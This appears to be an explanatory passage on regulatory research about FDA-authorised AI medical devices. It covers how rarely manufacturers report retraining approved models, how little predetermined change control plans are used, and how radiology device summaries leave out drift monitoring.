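Few manufacturers have reported retraining an approved model. Wu and colleagues examined 416 AI devices that the FDA had authorised by mid-2023. Manufacturers had updated 101 of them, mostly by adding functions or marketing claims, and reported retraining on new data for only six. The public documents for those six contained few details and gave the amount of data used for only three.

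Change control plans are still uncommon. *Use and public reporting of predetermined change control plans* (Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues, 2026) found them for 43 of the 794 AI devices that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025, or 5.4%. According to *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026), 72% of those plans reported all four elements the researchers looked for, including a way of notifying users.

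Use of the plans is growing in radiology. *Evaluating Transparency of Predetermined Change Control Plans in FDA-Cleared Radiology AI Devices*, a review of FDA data up to April 2026, found 34 radiology AI devices with plans, 22 of them cleared in 2025. None of the public summaries mentioned continuous performance monitoring or a level of drift that would trigger retraining. The plans themselves may include both, but hospitals buying the devices cannot tell from the summaries.

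None of these studies counts devices that adapt while in use. A plan may cover only occasional manual retraining or compatibility with a new scanner, so the 43 devices with plans may not all keep learning.
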